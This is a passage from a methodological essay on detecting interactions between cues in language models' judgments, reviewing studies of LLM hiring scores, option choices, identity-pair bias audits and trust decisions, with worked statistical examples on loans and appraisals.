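Expanding the cube produces the product term $-\frac{1}{8}b_0b_1b_2xz$, which disappears when $b_0$ is zero, that is, when the approval rate for an average applicant is 50 percent. In simulations, linear regressions falsely detected interactions at a rate of 88 percent, while logistic regressions, which use log-odds, stayed at the expected error rate.

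The interaction can even change sign depending on the scale. In an invented example by Rohrer and Arslan, a mentoring program reduces the share of employees who quit from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site workers and from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote workers. The reduction is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Both comparisons are correct, but a company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points.

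A bank that wants to know how many fewer loans it would approve after a change in debt should likewise use probabilities. Log-odds are more natural for studying how a language model combines cues, because the model computes a raw score for each possible token, and the log-odds of "approve" over "reject" are the difference between those two tokens' scores. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, which addresses the similar problem of whether two drugs interact, recommends reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

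### Interactions that no rescaling removes

In a crossover interaction, a cue raises the score at one value of a second cue and lowers it at a different value. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make these effects additive. For example, Slovic's stockbroker read a high dividend as good news for some companies and bad news for others. Researchers should check both cues for a reversal, because the lines in a graph may cross when one cue is on the horizontal axis but not when the other is. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether rescaling could remove an interaction.

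An interaction is harder to interpret when a cue has an effect at one value of another cue and none at the other. The rounded scores 6, 7, 7 and 7 came from an additive rule, but no strictly increasing transformation can make them additive, because it would have to turn a difference of zero into a positive one. An interaction that remains under every such transformation can therefore still be an artefact of rounding or of a limit on the scale.

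The if-then loan rule has this form, because debt doesn't change high earners' scores. The same pattern could appear if their score of 88 were the highest the model ever gives. To check, the researcher can lower the score with a third cue, years in the job. If the limit were the cause, debt should then start to matter. Under the if-then rule, a high earner with only one year in the job scores 82 whatever their debt.

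### Searching many pairs

Testing 15 pairs of cues at the 5 percent level gives a 54 percent chance of finding at least one false interaction if the tests are independent and the model is purely additive. Testing all 60 interaction parameters would produce three false findings on average. The simplest correction is to divide 5 percent by the number of tests, which sets the threshold for 15 pairs at 0.33 percent.

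Rahul and colleagues use a method that allows for correlated tests. They fit an additive model, flip the sign of each residual at random, and add it back to the prediction. This produces an artificial data set that keeps the main effects but has no systematic interaction. They repeat this 2,000 times, put all interactions on a common scale, and find the largest one in each artificial data set. They accept an interaction in the real data only if it is larger than 95 percent of these.

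A second experiment can also check whether an effect found in the first one holds up. *What Counts as Evidence* reports a pilot that suggested a large interaction between a source's quality and its independence. The researchers then chose their test in advance and ran it on six models. They could estimate the interaction for five of the models, and it was not significant in any of those five.

Researchers can also get the result they want by trying different prompts. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of statistically significant effects. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the wordings before the main test and reporting the results for all of them.

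The size of an interaction in points is more useful than its significance level, because with thousands of calls even tiny interactions become statistically significant. One measure of an interaction is how much the effect of moving one cue between its extreme values changes when a second cue moves between its own. If the scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 10 points, this measure has a standard error of 0.24 points. An interaction of one point would then usually pass the stricter threshold, although it might not change any loan decision.

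If two cues interact, the researcher can examine them with a finer grid. For example, crossing nine incomes with nine debts makes only 81 profiles when the other cues stay fixed.

### Crossed profiles and real cases

Brunswik would have objected to most of this, because he wanted researchers to study judgment in situations like those the judge normally faces. In a factorial design, income is unrelated to savings, and an applicant with five late payments is as likely to be rich as poor if the researcher includes those values. Dhami and colleagues suggest either sampling real situations at random or creating cases that preserve the properties of the real environment. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, calls Brunswik's demands a high methodological standard.

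Crossed profiles make interactions much easier to estimate. If two cues correlate at 0.9 among real applicants, the variance of each estimated weight is about five times as large as with uncorrelated cues. Important combinations may also be rare. In the earlier example, one applicant in 500 had both a past bankruptcy and high debt. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about two of them, but if the design crossed the two facts, a quarter of the profiles would have both.

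Real cases also introduce measurement error. In a crossed design the researcher sets every cue value, but in a study of loan files someone has to extract the cues from the text. Suppose two independent cues each have a reliability of 0.8. Their product then has a reliability of 0.64, so an interaction that accounts for 9 percent of the variance would appear to account for 5.8 percent.

Measurement can also create false interactions. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* warns that this can happen when researchers divide correlated cues into categories. For example, a judge might add two cues that each run from 1 to 3, while the researcher records 1 as low and both 2 and 3 as high. Cases with two low cues score 2. If the high cue is always a 2 in cases with only one high cue, those cases score 3. If half the cases with two high cues have two 2s and half have two 3s, they average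 5. The first high cue then appears to add one point and the second two, even though the judge simply added the cues.

The variance shares from a factorial design may not hold for real applicants, because they depend on the values the researcher chose and on how often each combination occurs. The design can also produce contradictory profiles. Rahul and colleagues assigned most identity attributes independently to estimate every combination, and they acknowledge that this made the profiles less realistic. Some profiles described a man as lesbian, and an apparent interaction there might be the model's reaction to the contradiction. The researchers excluded some implausible pairings of caste and religion. A loan researcher should likewise avoid giving a 20-year-old nine years in the current job, even though leaving out profiles complicates the analysis.

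Some of the conflict disappears once the researcher has a score for every profile. The researcher can weight each profile by how often it occurs among real applicants, then refit the linear model to see how well a weighted sum would describe the scores in that population. As with the judge who required two things, the linear share may be higher when the cues are correlated. The researcher can then give the language model a few hundred real files and check whether the fitted policy predicts its scores. Poor predictions would suggest that the language model uses something missing from the profiles, or that it treats full documents differently from short lists of facts.

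### How much each cue counts

A cue's raw regression weight is how much the score changes for each extra unit of the cue when the other cues are held fixed. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues that this weight is the best measure of a cue's importance because it doesn't depend on how the cues correlate. In an experiment with 14 judges and three patterns of correlation among the cues, the raw weights did not change significantly, while standardized weights and two kinds of correlation did. Fourteen judges are too few to show that the raw weights stayed exactly the same, but if the policy is linear, the algebra also implies that they don't depend on how the cues correlate.

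The weighted sum in the loan example adds half a point per thousand dollars of income and subtracts one point per thousand dollars of debt, with job tenure fixed. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, debts have one of 10,000 dollars, and the two are uncorrelated, the standardized weights are 0.71 for income and −0.71 for debt. Doubling the standard deviation of debts changes them to 0.45 and −0.89, which makes income look less important even though the policy and its raw weights are the same.

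Simple correlations are no more stable. With the original spreads, the correlation between income and the score is 0.71 when income and debt are unrelated. It falls to 0.50 when income and debt correlate at 0.5, because people with higher incomes then tend to have more debt, which lowers their scores.

Raw weights are hard to compare because a thousand dollars and a year in the job are different units. Researchers can instead compare the effects of a realistic change in each cue. Moving from the lowest to the highest value in the design adds 25 points for income, subtracts 20 for debt and adds 16 for job tenure. This ranking still depends on the values the researchers chose, but anyone can see what they were. If two cues interact, as income and debt do under the if-then rule, reporting the effect of one cue at each value of the other is more informative than reporting an average.

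### What else a cue tells the model

Even an exactly measured weight may reflect something other than the intended cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for health, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers.

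The type of signal mattered more than the race it was meant to convey. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of signal was the same, but at only 0.66 between different types of signal for users of the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race received the higher or more favorable answers. One model never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers showed the largest differences between dialect and standard English. The form of the sentences can therefore change an answer even when the model's output doesn't include the inference the researcher intended.

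Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals, reporting the results for each, and checking what else each one conveys. These precautions also apply to loan applications. "Owes 30,000 dollars" and "struggles with 30,000 dollars of debt" state the same amount, but the second also suggests trouble with payments. Nine years in one job implies that the applicant isn't very young, so an apparent interaction between job tenure and income might be one between age and income. To check this, the researcher can state the applicant's age in every profile, using an age that is plausible for all the job tenures. If the interaction then disappears, the model was probably using job tenure as a sign of age.

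## Language models rating and choosing between profiles

Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers, has run a test much like the one proposed for the bank's loan scores. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) invented software developer profiles and job descriptions and paired them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model already used on the marketplace, then rated each pair's probability of hiring from 0 to 10.

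The profiles varied in experience (one, five or nine years), skills, daily rate, reputation on the marketplace, availability, past employer and education. The first name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Every job required five years' experience and offered 400 euros a day, but the jobs varied in the size of the company, the recruiter's gender, whether the work was full-time and whether it was on site. Combining 10,800 profiles with 16 jobs gave 172,800 pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues call this a full factorial design, although crossing all the values they list would give 21,600 profiles.

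The model scored each pair three times at temperature zero, the setting that favors the most likely token, and the researchers averaged the scores. The model had to give each score before a short justification, so the justification could not influence the score.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2025), the workshop version of the paper, lists the largest effect of each cue. It compares profiles with a strong candidate from the majority group, a European man with a master's degree who matches the job in every respect.

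| Difference from the strong candidate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No projects, ratings or badge on the marketplace | −1.19 |
| A distantly related skill | −0.69 |
| A daily rate away from the budget | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site job | −0.50 |
| Part-time or full-time mismatch | −0.09 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Past employer smaller or in another industry | −0.05 at most |
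| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 |

The names and the part-time mismatch had no statistically significant effects. Some cues had curved effects. Rates both below and above the budget lowered the score, and nine years of experience added only 0.07 points over five. The regression could fit these curves because it had a separate weight for each value of a cue.

### How additive the scores are

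The additive regression explained 90 percent of the variance in the scores. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent interactions, explained 93 percent of the variance in its own training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the model's evaluation logic is "largely additive in practice".

Most of that fit comes from one cue, experience. Its three levels were equally common and moved the score by −2.25, 0 and 0.07 points, which produces a variance of 1.16. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so their total variance was 1.69, and experience alone accounts for about 69 percent of it. The other cues together explain about 21 percent, leaving 10 percent unexplained. So among freelancers with the same experience, the additive regression explains only about two-thirds of the variance. A weighted sum also explains about two-thirds of the variance in the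 decisions of the judge who approves only applicants with both a steady job and a clean record.

Random variation can't explain much of the unexplained 10 percent of the variance. Only 2.48 percent of pairs received different scores on different runs, and the scores never differed by more than one point. This variation accounts for at most 0.2 percent of the variance in the averages. Rounding could explain more. Rounding an additive rule would leave about 5 percent of the variance unexplained if the model answers in whole points, or about 1 percent if it answers in half points.

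The jobs may explain another part. The regression included the freelancers' cues and several features for whether the freelancer matched the job, but not company size or the other job features by themselves. If the model gave everyone a lower score when the company was large, the regression would miss this effect even though it is additive. The forest would miss it too, because it had the same inputs.

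The matching features also make the policy look more additive than it is. In the regression, a preference for remote work lowers the score by half a point only when the job is on site, which is an interaction. But Hoffmann and colleagues coded this mismatch as a single predictor, so its whole effect counts as additive. With separate predictors for the freelancer's preference and the job's location, about a third of the variance from this effect, or about 1 percent of the total variance, would count as an interaction. They also coded each combination of completed projects, ratings and badge as one level of reputation, so any interaction among those three counts as additive.

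The forest's extra 3 points are hard to interpret. Fit measured on training data usually overstates how well a forest predicts, but a forest of shallow trees can also miss real interactions. A better test would hold out all 16 pairs for some of the profiles and predict their scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues don't report any interactions between professional cues, which are the most obvious ones to look for. One of the model's justifications suggests that rate and experience may interact. The model wrote that a freelancer's "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". If that is why low rates reduce the score, they should reduce it less when the profile states nine years of experience. Researchers could test this with the existing scores.

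"Largely additive" is therefore a fair description of the variance across these profiles, in which a fifth of the possible combinations of reputation and a third of the levels of experience were very weak. It is much less informative about how the model distinguishes between candidates who all have enough experience, and a recruiter would usually be choosing among such candidates.

### Different penalties for different people

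Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether gender, ethnicity and education changed the effects of the other cues. An Arab man's name lowered the score of an otherwise ideal candidate by 0.026 points. But it reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.071 points, or about 3 percent, so an inexperienced man with an Arab name scored slightly higher than his European counterpart. The penalty for having no reputation on the marketplace was 0.068 points, or about 6 percent, larger for Arab men.

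When the candidate had a woman's name, the model penalized experience in a different industry and low rates more heavily, and inexperience and high rates less heavily. An otherwise ideal candidate lost nearly 0.10 points for having a bachelor's degree, but the degree reduced the penalties for inexperience (by 0.066 points) and for preferring remote work (by 0.043), and slightly increased the penalties for mismatched skills.

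Hoffmann and colleagues describe these as "fundamentally different evaluation criteria", which seems too strong for changes of a few hundredths of a point. The interaction between an Arab name and inexperience accounts for only about 0.015 percent of the variance. Still, some individuals can be affected much more than the average. If the model answers in half points, an average change of 0.071 points could mean that one freelancer in seven gained half a point and the others gained nothing.

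Repeated runs hardly differed, so these interactions are not just sampling noise in the model's answers. They could still depend on the names chosen or on the single prompt wording, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A response scale that compresses low scores could also shrink the penalties for anyone whose score starts lower. This fits much of the pattern for bachelor's degrees, but not the larger reputation penalty for Arab men.

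### Other jobs and rankings

The job description also changed the weights. The model penalized inexperience more when the company was large or the job was full-time. For remote jobs, it gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation, and scored women and Arab men slightly lower. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the developers with people who write web content designed to rank well in search engines. The additive regression explained 86.5 percent of the variance. Skills counted for much more than they had for developers, although the researchers note that this may reflect the particular skills they chose. Women received significantly lower scores on average, and Arab men slightly higher ones. A woman's name had no average effect among the developers, so an audit of that occupation alone would have missed the penalty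 for women.

The weights changed again when the model ranked three developers for the same job. Skills became by far the most important cue, while experience and reputation lost much of their weight. Names, education and past employers counted for more. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that minor cues matter more when the model has to distinguish between similar candidates.

Part of this shift could come from dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights. When experience loses weight, the other cues' shares rise even if their effects stay the same. A ranking also limits how far a serious weakness can lower a profile, since none can fall below third place. That could shrink the lead of experience over skills, but it is unlikely to put skills so far ahead, so the model probably did weigh the cues differently in the two tasks. The exact difference between the tasks is unclear, because the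 ranking prompt printed in the paper repeats the scoring prompt.

### Choosing between two options

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also tested whether combinations of cues improve predictions, but on new cases. The models they tested chose between two options described by four attributes. For example, a model might have to choose which of two drugs would do more for patients over five years, given whether each drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability were low, medium or high. Other problems were about public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

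The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one version that reasons before answering and another that reasons little or not at all, for a total of eight settings. In each setting, they used 400 pairs of options per topic to fit models of the choices and another 100 to test those models. Every pair appeared in two attribute orders, with the options in both positions, and the language model answered each presentation three times.

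The simplest model of the choices is linear in the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = b_0 + b_1d_1 + b_2d_2 + b_3d_3 + b_4d_4$$

Each $d$ is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. A second model gives one-level and two-level differences separate weights to allow for curvature. The third looks up how often the language model chose A in training problems with the same pattern of four differences, so it can fit combinations.

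| Model of the choices | Correct predictions of new choices | Prediction error (log loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80.39 percent | 1.2068 |
| Additive with curvature | 80.45 percent | 1.1951 |
| Lookup by pattern | 80.56 percent | 1.2035 |

The lookup model correctly predicted only about 50 more of the 28,800 test answers than the linear model. The additive model with curvature did best on log loss, a more sensitive measure. The weights mattered much more, since a rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted only 69.2 percent of the choices.

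The linear model was also close to the highest accuracy possible. Two answers to the same problem, across its versions and repeats, agreed 73.3 percent of the time. If a language model gives its usual answer with probability $q$, two of its answers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 73.3 percent implies a $q$ of 0.84, or a lower average if some problems produce more stable answers than others. So a rule based only on the attributes could predict at most about 84 percent of the answers. The uncertainty in the agreement rate puts this limit between 80 and 87 percent, and interactions could add only a few points anywhere in that range.

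### What the lookup model could miss

Four differences with five possible values each make 625 patterns, more than the 400 training pairs. But only 464 of these patterns involve a trade-off, and swapping the two options turns each of those into another, which leaves 232 distinct problems. Some are much more common than others. If the researchers drew the levels evenly at random, about 16 percent of the test problems would have a pattern that never occurred in training.

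For those problems, the lookup model simply repeats the prediction of the additive model with curvature. For the others, it mixes the two:

$$p = \frac{k + \lambda p_0}{n + \lambda}$$

Here the language model chose A in $k$ of the $n$ training answers with this pattern, $p_0$ is the additive prediction, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of the additive prediction. Freedman and Toni chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation from values between 0.5 and 100. A pattern that appeared in one training pair has six answers. If $\lambda$ is 20, these answers have a weight of 6/26, or 23 percent, and the additive prediction has the other 77 percent. This shrinkage is sensible when data are scarce, but it lets the lookup model depart from additivity only for common patterns.

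The lookup model also has a more basic limitation that more data would not remove. It receives only the differences between the options, but an attribute's effect could depend on the actual levels. Suppose a language model gives more weight to a drug's efficacy when the drug is also safe. In one problem, drug A is high on efficacy and safety and drug B is medium on both. In another, A is medium on both and B is low on both. B has better durability in both problems. The differences are the same, but the interaction helps A in the first problem and hurts it in the second.

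Such an interaction might be the product of the two levels, coded as −1, 0 and 1. If all levels are equally common, its effects would then average to zero within every pattern of differences, and the lookup model could miss it almost entirely. Adding one product for each pair of attributes would need only six more weights, and 4,800 training answers per topic and setting should easily be enough to estimate them.

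The study is good evidence that a weighted sum predicts most of these choices, and the limit of about 84 percent leaves little room for anything else to improve the predictions on average. The near-tie with the lookup model is weaker evidence than it seems. A rule such as rejecting any drug with low safety could still determine the choices in a small group of problems.

Freedman and Toni also tested choices between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, using six attributes. The linear model predicted 84.7 percent of GPT-5-mini's new choices and 89.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's. They did not report a lookup model for this task.

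### Reasons the models gave

After each choice, the language model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni compared that attribute with the captured driver, the attribute that contributed most to the option predicted by the linear model. The two matched in 61.0 percent of answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same language model to score how decisive each attribute was, and the highest-scoring attribute matched the captured driver 61.3 percent of the time.

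The 61 percent match rate is best judged against a realistic range of about 50 to 80 percent, rather than against random guessing among four attributes. The captured driver is almost always an attribute on which the predicted option is better, and often there are only one or two of those. By a rough calculation, a model that randomly named any attribute favoring its choice would therefore match the driver about half the time. The upper limit is about 80 percent because the linear model predicts the wrong option for about one answer in five, and a sensible reason for the actual choice then almost always counts as a mismatch.

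Some mismatches also occurred when the two largest contributions were close in size. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option that the language model chose. The stated attribute differed from the driver in 42.0 percent of answers where the two largest contributions were most similar, compared with 11.0 percent where they were furthest apart.

Reasoning improved the match for the GPT and Qwen models on all three topics. On public policies, for example, GPT-5-nano's match rose from 55 to 75 percent. The reasoning version of Ministral, a separately trained model, did worse than the ordinary version, and its choices were harder to predict.

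The models rarely named an irrelevant attribute. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3 percent of answers, and it was the captured driver in at most 1.6 percent.

To find out whether the stated or the captured driver had more influence, the researchers changed the options. They either removed an attribute or set it to medium for both options, then checked whether the language model's choice changed. They did this for GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen on policies and Ministral on software, all in the versions without extended reasoning. In 314 cases, the stated and captured drivers were different attributes:

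| Change to the options | Choice changed after altering the captured driver | Choice changed after altering the stated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2 percent | 36.0 percent |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6 percent | 30.6 percent |

The captured driver clearly mattered more in these cases. The stated driver may have mattered very little, because two answers to the same unaltered problem differed about 27 percent of the time across the whole study, which is not far below 31 or 36 percent. The 27 percent figure includes changes in order and position, so it isn't an exact baseline for this experiment.

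The effects of changing the options also support the captured weights. For Ministral, the weights on the four software attributes made up 38, 28, 20 and 14 percent of their total, and the effects of setting each attribute to medium made up 37, 30, 19 and 13 percent of theirs. The match was looser for Qwen, where two attributes with nearly equal weights swapped ranks. An additive policy would produce such agreement, but average effects can also agree with the weights when some attributes interact.

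### Comparisons with people

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* tested an interaction predicted by behavioral economics, in which people buying a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price than people replacing something they need. Twelve language models chose between standard and premium products. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or something similar.

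But this context rarely changed the weights as the theory predicts. The researchers could measure the effects of price and quality for ten of the models, using five kinds of context. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context showed both predicted changes, close to the 25 percent expected if the directions were random. In another 12 percent, both changes were the opposite of those predicted, and the rest showed one predicted change and one opposite change. The context did change the weights, often by amounts the researchers could measure precisely, but the directions varied across models and kinds of context.

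Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compared models with people directly in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025). They ran 43,200 simulated judgments with five models and recruited about 1,000 people. The models and participants decided, for example, how much to lend to the owner of a small business, whether to trust a babysitter, or how much to donate to the founder of a charity. They also rated the competence, integrity and benevolence of the person they were judging, which psychologists regard as the main components of trustworthiness.

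Both people and models favored those who seemed competent, honest and well-meaning. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), Hebrew University's press statement about the study, describes the models as more rigid than people. It compares their judgments of the three traits to "separate columns in a spreadsheet" and says that people blend the traits into a single impression.

Lerman and Dover's study can't show whether people combine the traits configurally while models add them up, because its regressions contain no interactions and so describe both with a weighted sum. A better fit for the models would not settle the matter either. Each person judged only one profile, so differences between people could lower the fit even if everyone followed the same rule. Suppose every person applied the same weighted sum, but some were more generous than others. If generosity varied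 as much as the part of the judgments that depends on the traits, a regression across all the people would explain only 50 percent of the variance. A regression for a single model with the same weights and no random variation would explain 100 percent.

Another difficulty is that the regressions predict the decision from the judge's own ratings of the three traits, made in the same session, rather than from the facts that the researchers varied in the profiles. They therefore show how well a judge's ratings fit that judge's decision. A model that writes its ratings first can read them when it decides, which could make the two agree more closely.

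"Holistic" could instead mean that people's three ratings tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which someone who seems honest also seems more competent. Correlations among the ratings are the right evidence for that claim. But a halo affects how people judge each trait, and people could still decide by adding up the three ratings. Correlated cues also make the weights harder to estimate, so a regression might produce irregular weights even if people treat the traits equally.

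These problems affect the findings about age, religion and gender less, because the researchers varied those facts while keeping the rest of the profile the same. The facts affected the models' decisions most when money was involved. Older people often received better outcomes, but some models treated them worse in some situations. Hebrew University also describes the models' biases as more systematic than people's, and sometimes stronger. The study can compare the average size of a bias in people and in models, but each person made only one judgment, so it can't show how consistently any individual applies a bias. Measuring that would require each person to judge many profiles, as the models did.

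## Experiments in which one cue changes the effect of another

Weighted sums predicted most of the models' hiring scores and drug choices, but a weighted sum can fit well even when two cues interact strongly in a rare group, as in the example of bankruptcy and high debt. Suppose 60 of 10,000 loan applicants share an unusual pair of facts, and a language model scores them higher than a weighted sum predicts, by one standard deviation of the sum's prediction errors. If the sum explains 80 percent of the variance in scores, adding this interaction would raise that only to about 80.1 percent.

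A test aimed at those 60 applicants would find the interaction easily. The average of 60 scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.13 standard deviations, so the shift is nearly eight times its standard error. Even a researcher who tested 700 pairs of facts and corrected for all of them would need a shift of only about four standard errors. In 2026 several groups ran targeted tests of this kind on descriptions of people, conflicting evidence and shopping.

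### Pairs of identities

In November 2026, Rahul and colleagues reported an audit of 13 open models, using descriptions of 10,000 invented people in India. Each description gave the person's gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste, and placed the person in an everyday scene such as a crowd waiting for a ferry. The models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items. The researchers combined these ratings into nine scores for traits such as extraversion, anxiety and depression, and tested 738 pairs of identities, such as transgender and queer, each shared by at least 50 people.

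Many earlier audits reported an interaction whenever a model treated a combination of identities worse than either identity alone. But this can also happen when the effects simply add. If one fact lowers a loan score by 10 points and another lowers it by 15, an applicant with both loses 25 points, which is more than either loss alone, even though the two facts don't interact.

The same mistake can occur when a model rates several traits. In an example from the audit, being a woman raises a model's anxiety rating by 3 points and being Muslim raises its depression rating by 4, compared with a Hindu man. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on one scale and 4 on the other. Her distance from the Hindu man is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, which is more than either 3 or 4, so the older rule counts this as an interaction even though the effects only add. The rule can also miss a real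 interaction when two identities shift the ratings in opposite directions, because their effects partly cancel and the ratings for the combination can stay close to the average.

Rahul and colleagues instead measured how far each combination was from the sum. They fitted an additive regression to all the ratings, with a separate weight for every value of the six attributes, and averaged what the regression left unexplained for each pair of identities $a$ and $b$:

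$$\delta(a, b) = \left\| \frac{1}{n_{ab}} \sum_{i \in ab} (y_i - \hat{y}_i) \right\|$$

Here $y_i$ is the list of ratings for person $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the additive prediction, and $n_{ab}$ is the number of people with both identities. The double bars denote the length of the list of averages, the square root of the sum of their squares. The researchers call $\delta$ the additive residual distance. Apart from noise, it is zero for the Muslim woman in the example, and it grows when the ratings for a combination differ from the additive prediction in any direction.

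### How often the audit method is wrong

To measure false alarms, the researchers built 150 data sets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing all interactions. Any pair a method flagged was therefore a false alarm. On average, the older rule flagged 66.1 of the 738 pairs in each data set, and the additive residual distance flagged 0.09, or about one pair in every 11 data sets.

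Most of the older rule's false alarms came from its significance test, which shuffled the identities among the people. Shuffling removes the effect of each identity as well as any interaction, so a significant result showed only that identity had some effect. With a test that preserved the separate effects, the older rule raised almost no false alarms. But when the researchers added interactions of one standard deviation to the data, the older rule detected only 32 percent of them, compared with 84 percent for the additive residual distance.

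This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the added interactions copied a pattern the method had already found in real answers. The method did less well when an interaction affected only one of the 82 questionnaire items, because it measures distance over all the items, which dilutes such a change. It found 53 percent of these interactions. Separate regressions for each item found 97 percent, but nearly half of the pairs they flagged were false.

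The new method was also less reliable when answers were whole numbers. Rounding can create interactions even when the underlying rule is additive, and with rounded answers the method produced a false alarm in 20 percent of data sets. The rate rises to 40 percent if pairs in which rounding alone created a detectable interaction also count as false alarms. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7 percent. The extra flags therefore came from real departures from additivity that rounding had introduced. Since the audited models also answered in whole numbers, a single flagged pair is weak evidence of configural judgment.

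### Which identities interacted

In the models' real answers, the additive residual distance flagged an average of 3.0 percent of the pairs (22 of 738), and the older rule flagged 7.1 percent (52). Only about nine pairs were flagged by both. Most of the pairs the older rule flagged were therefore not detectably different from addition, and it missed more than half of the pairs that were detectably different.

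Pairs combining gender identity with sexual orientation made up less than 2 percent of all pairs but a third of the flags. All 13 models departed from the sum for queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people, and 12 did so for queer men. These flags are not fully independent, because a strong interaction in one pair distorts the regression's predictions for related pairs. After the researchers accounted for the interaction between transgender and queer, the interaction for queer men remained in only 4 of the 12 models.

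The departures were small on any one trait. For example, a typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points less anxious than the sum predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. The distance was easier to detect because it combined small departures on several traits. The demographic interactions in the freelancer study were similarly small for an average profile, at a few hundredths of a point on a 10-point scale.

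A follow-up experiment gave stronger evidence that the labels themselves caused the interactions. The researchers wrote four versions of each description, which differed only in whether the person was a man or transgender, and heterosexual or queer. They then calculated how much the effect of changing one label depended on the other. For comparison, they did the same for two changes that they didn't expect to interact much, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

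| Labels changed | Typical size of the interaction | Models in which it clearly exceeded the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle class to upper middle class (yardstick) | 0.47 | |

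The interaction between caste and class shows what a targeted test can add. Brahmins rank highest in the traditional caste hierarchy, which excluded Dalits as untouchable. The main audit flagged no pair involving caste in more than four models, and many of its combinations of caste and class described fewer than 50 people. The follow-up rewrote the descriptions to create as many cases as were needed.

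The researchers tested five of the models on a new sample of 5,000 people. The strongest interactions replicated, but only about half of all the flagged pairs were significant again. Some real but weak interactions probably missed significance because the new sample was half the size of the original.

The direction of the interactions was less stable than which pairs of cues interacted. Under the main wording, 10 of the 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the sum of the separate effects of gender identity and orientation predicted. The researchers then tested 12 of the models with two new wordings of the prompts. Seven of these 12 had attributed less anxiety than predicted under the original wording, but only five did under one new wording and one under the other. At least two of four key pairs of gender identity and orientation still interacted in most of the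 12 models.

It's hard to say whether the task warranted these interactions, because there are no correct ratings for invented people. The labels may overlap. A reader who learns that someone is transgender may already half expect "queer", so that word should change the ratings less than it would for a man. This could explain why anxiety rose by less than the sum of the two effects. But it wouldn't explain why the anxiety result changed with the wording, since the overlap would be the same in every version.

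### Why a cue's weight should depend on its reliability

For some tasks, it is possible to work out which interaction a good judge should show. Suppose the bank has two appraisals of the house that secures a loan, $x_A$ from Appraiser A and $x_B$ from Appraiser B. It estimates the value as a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = w x_A + (1 - w) x_B$$

If the appraisers' errors are independent, average zero, and have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the variance of the bank's error is

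$$w^2 \sigma_A^2 + (1 - w)^2 \sigma_B^2$$

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $2w\sigma_A^2 = 2(1 - w)\sigma_B^2$, and so

$$w = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

If the standard deviations are 1 for Appraiser A and 2 for Appraiser B, in units of 10,000 dollars, Appraiser A's weight is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. If Appraiser A's standard deviation rises to 2, Appraiser A's weight falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and Appraiser B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although nothing about Appraiser B has changed.

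This is an interaction between an appraisal and the appraiser's reliability. An extra 10,000 dollars in Appraiser A's figure should add 8,000 dollars to the estimate when A is careful and 5,000 when A is not. A bank that kept A's weight at 0.8 after A became less careful would have a typical error of about 16,500 dollars, compared with 14,100 at the best weight, 0.5.

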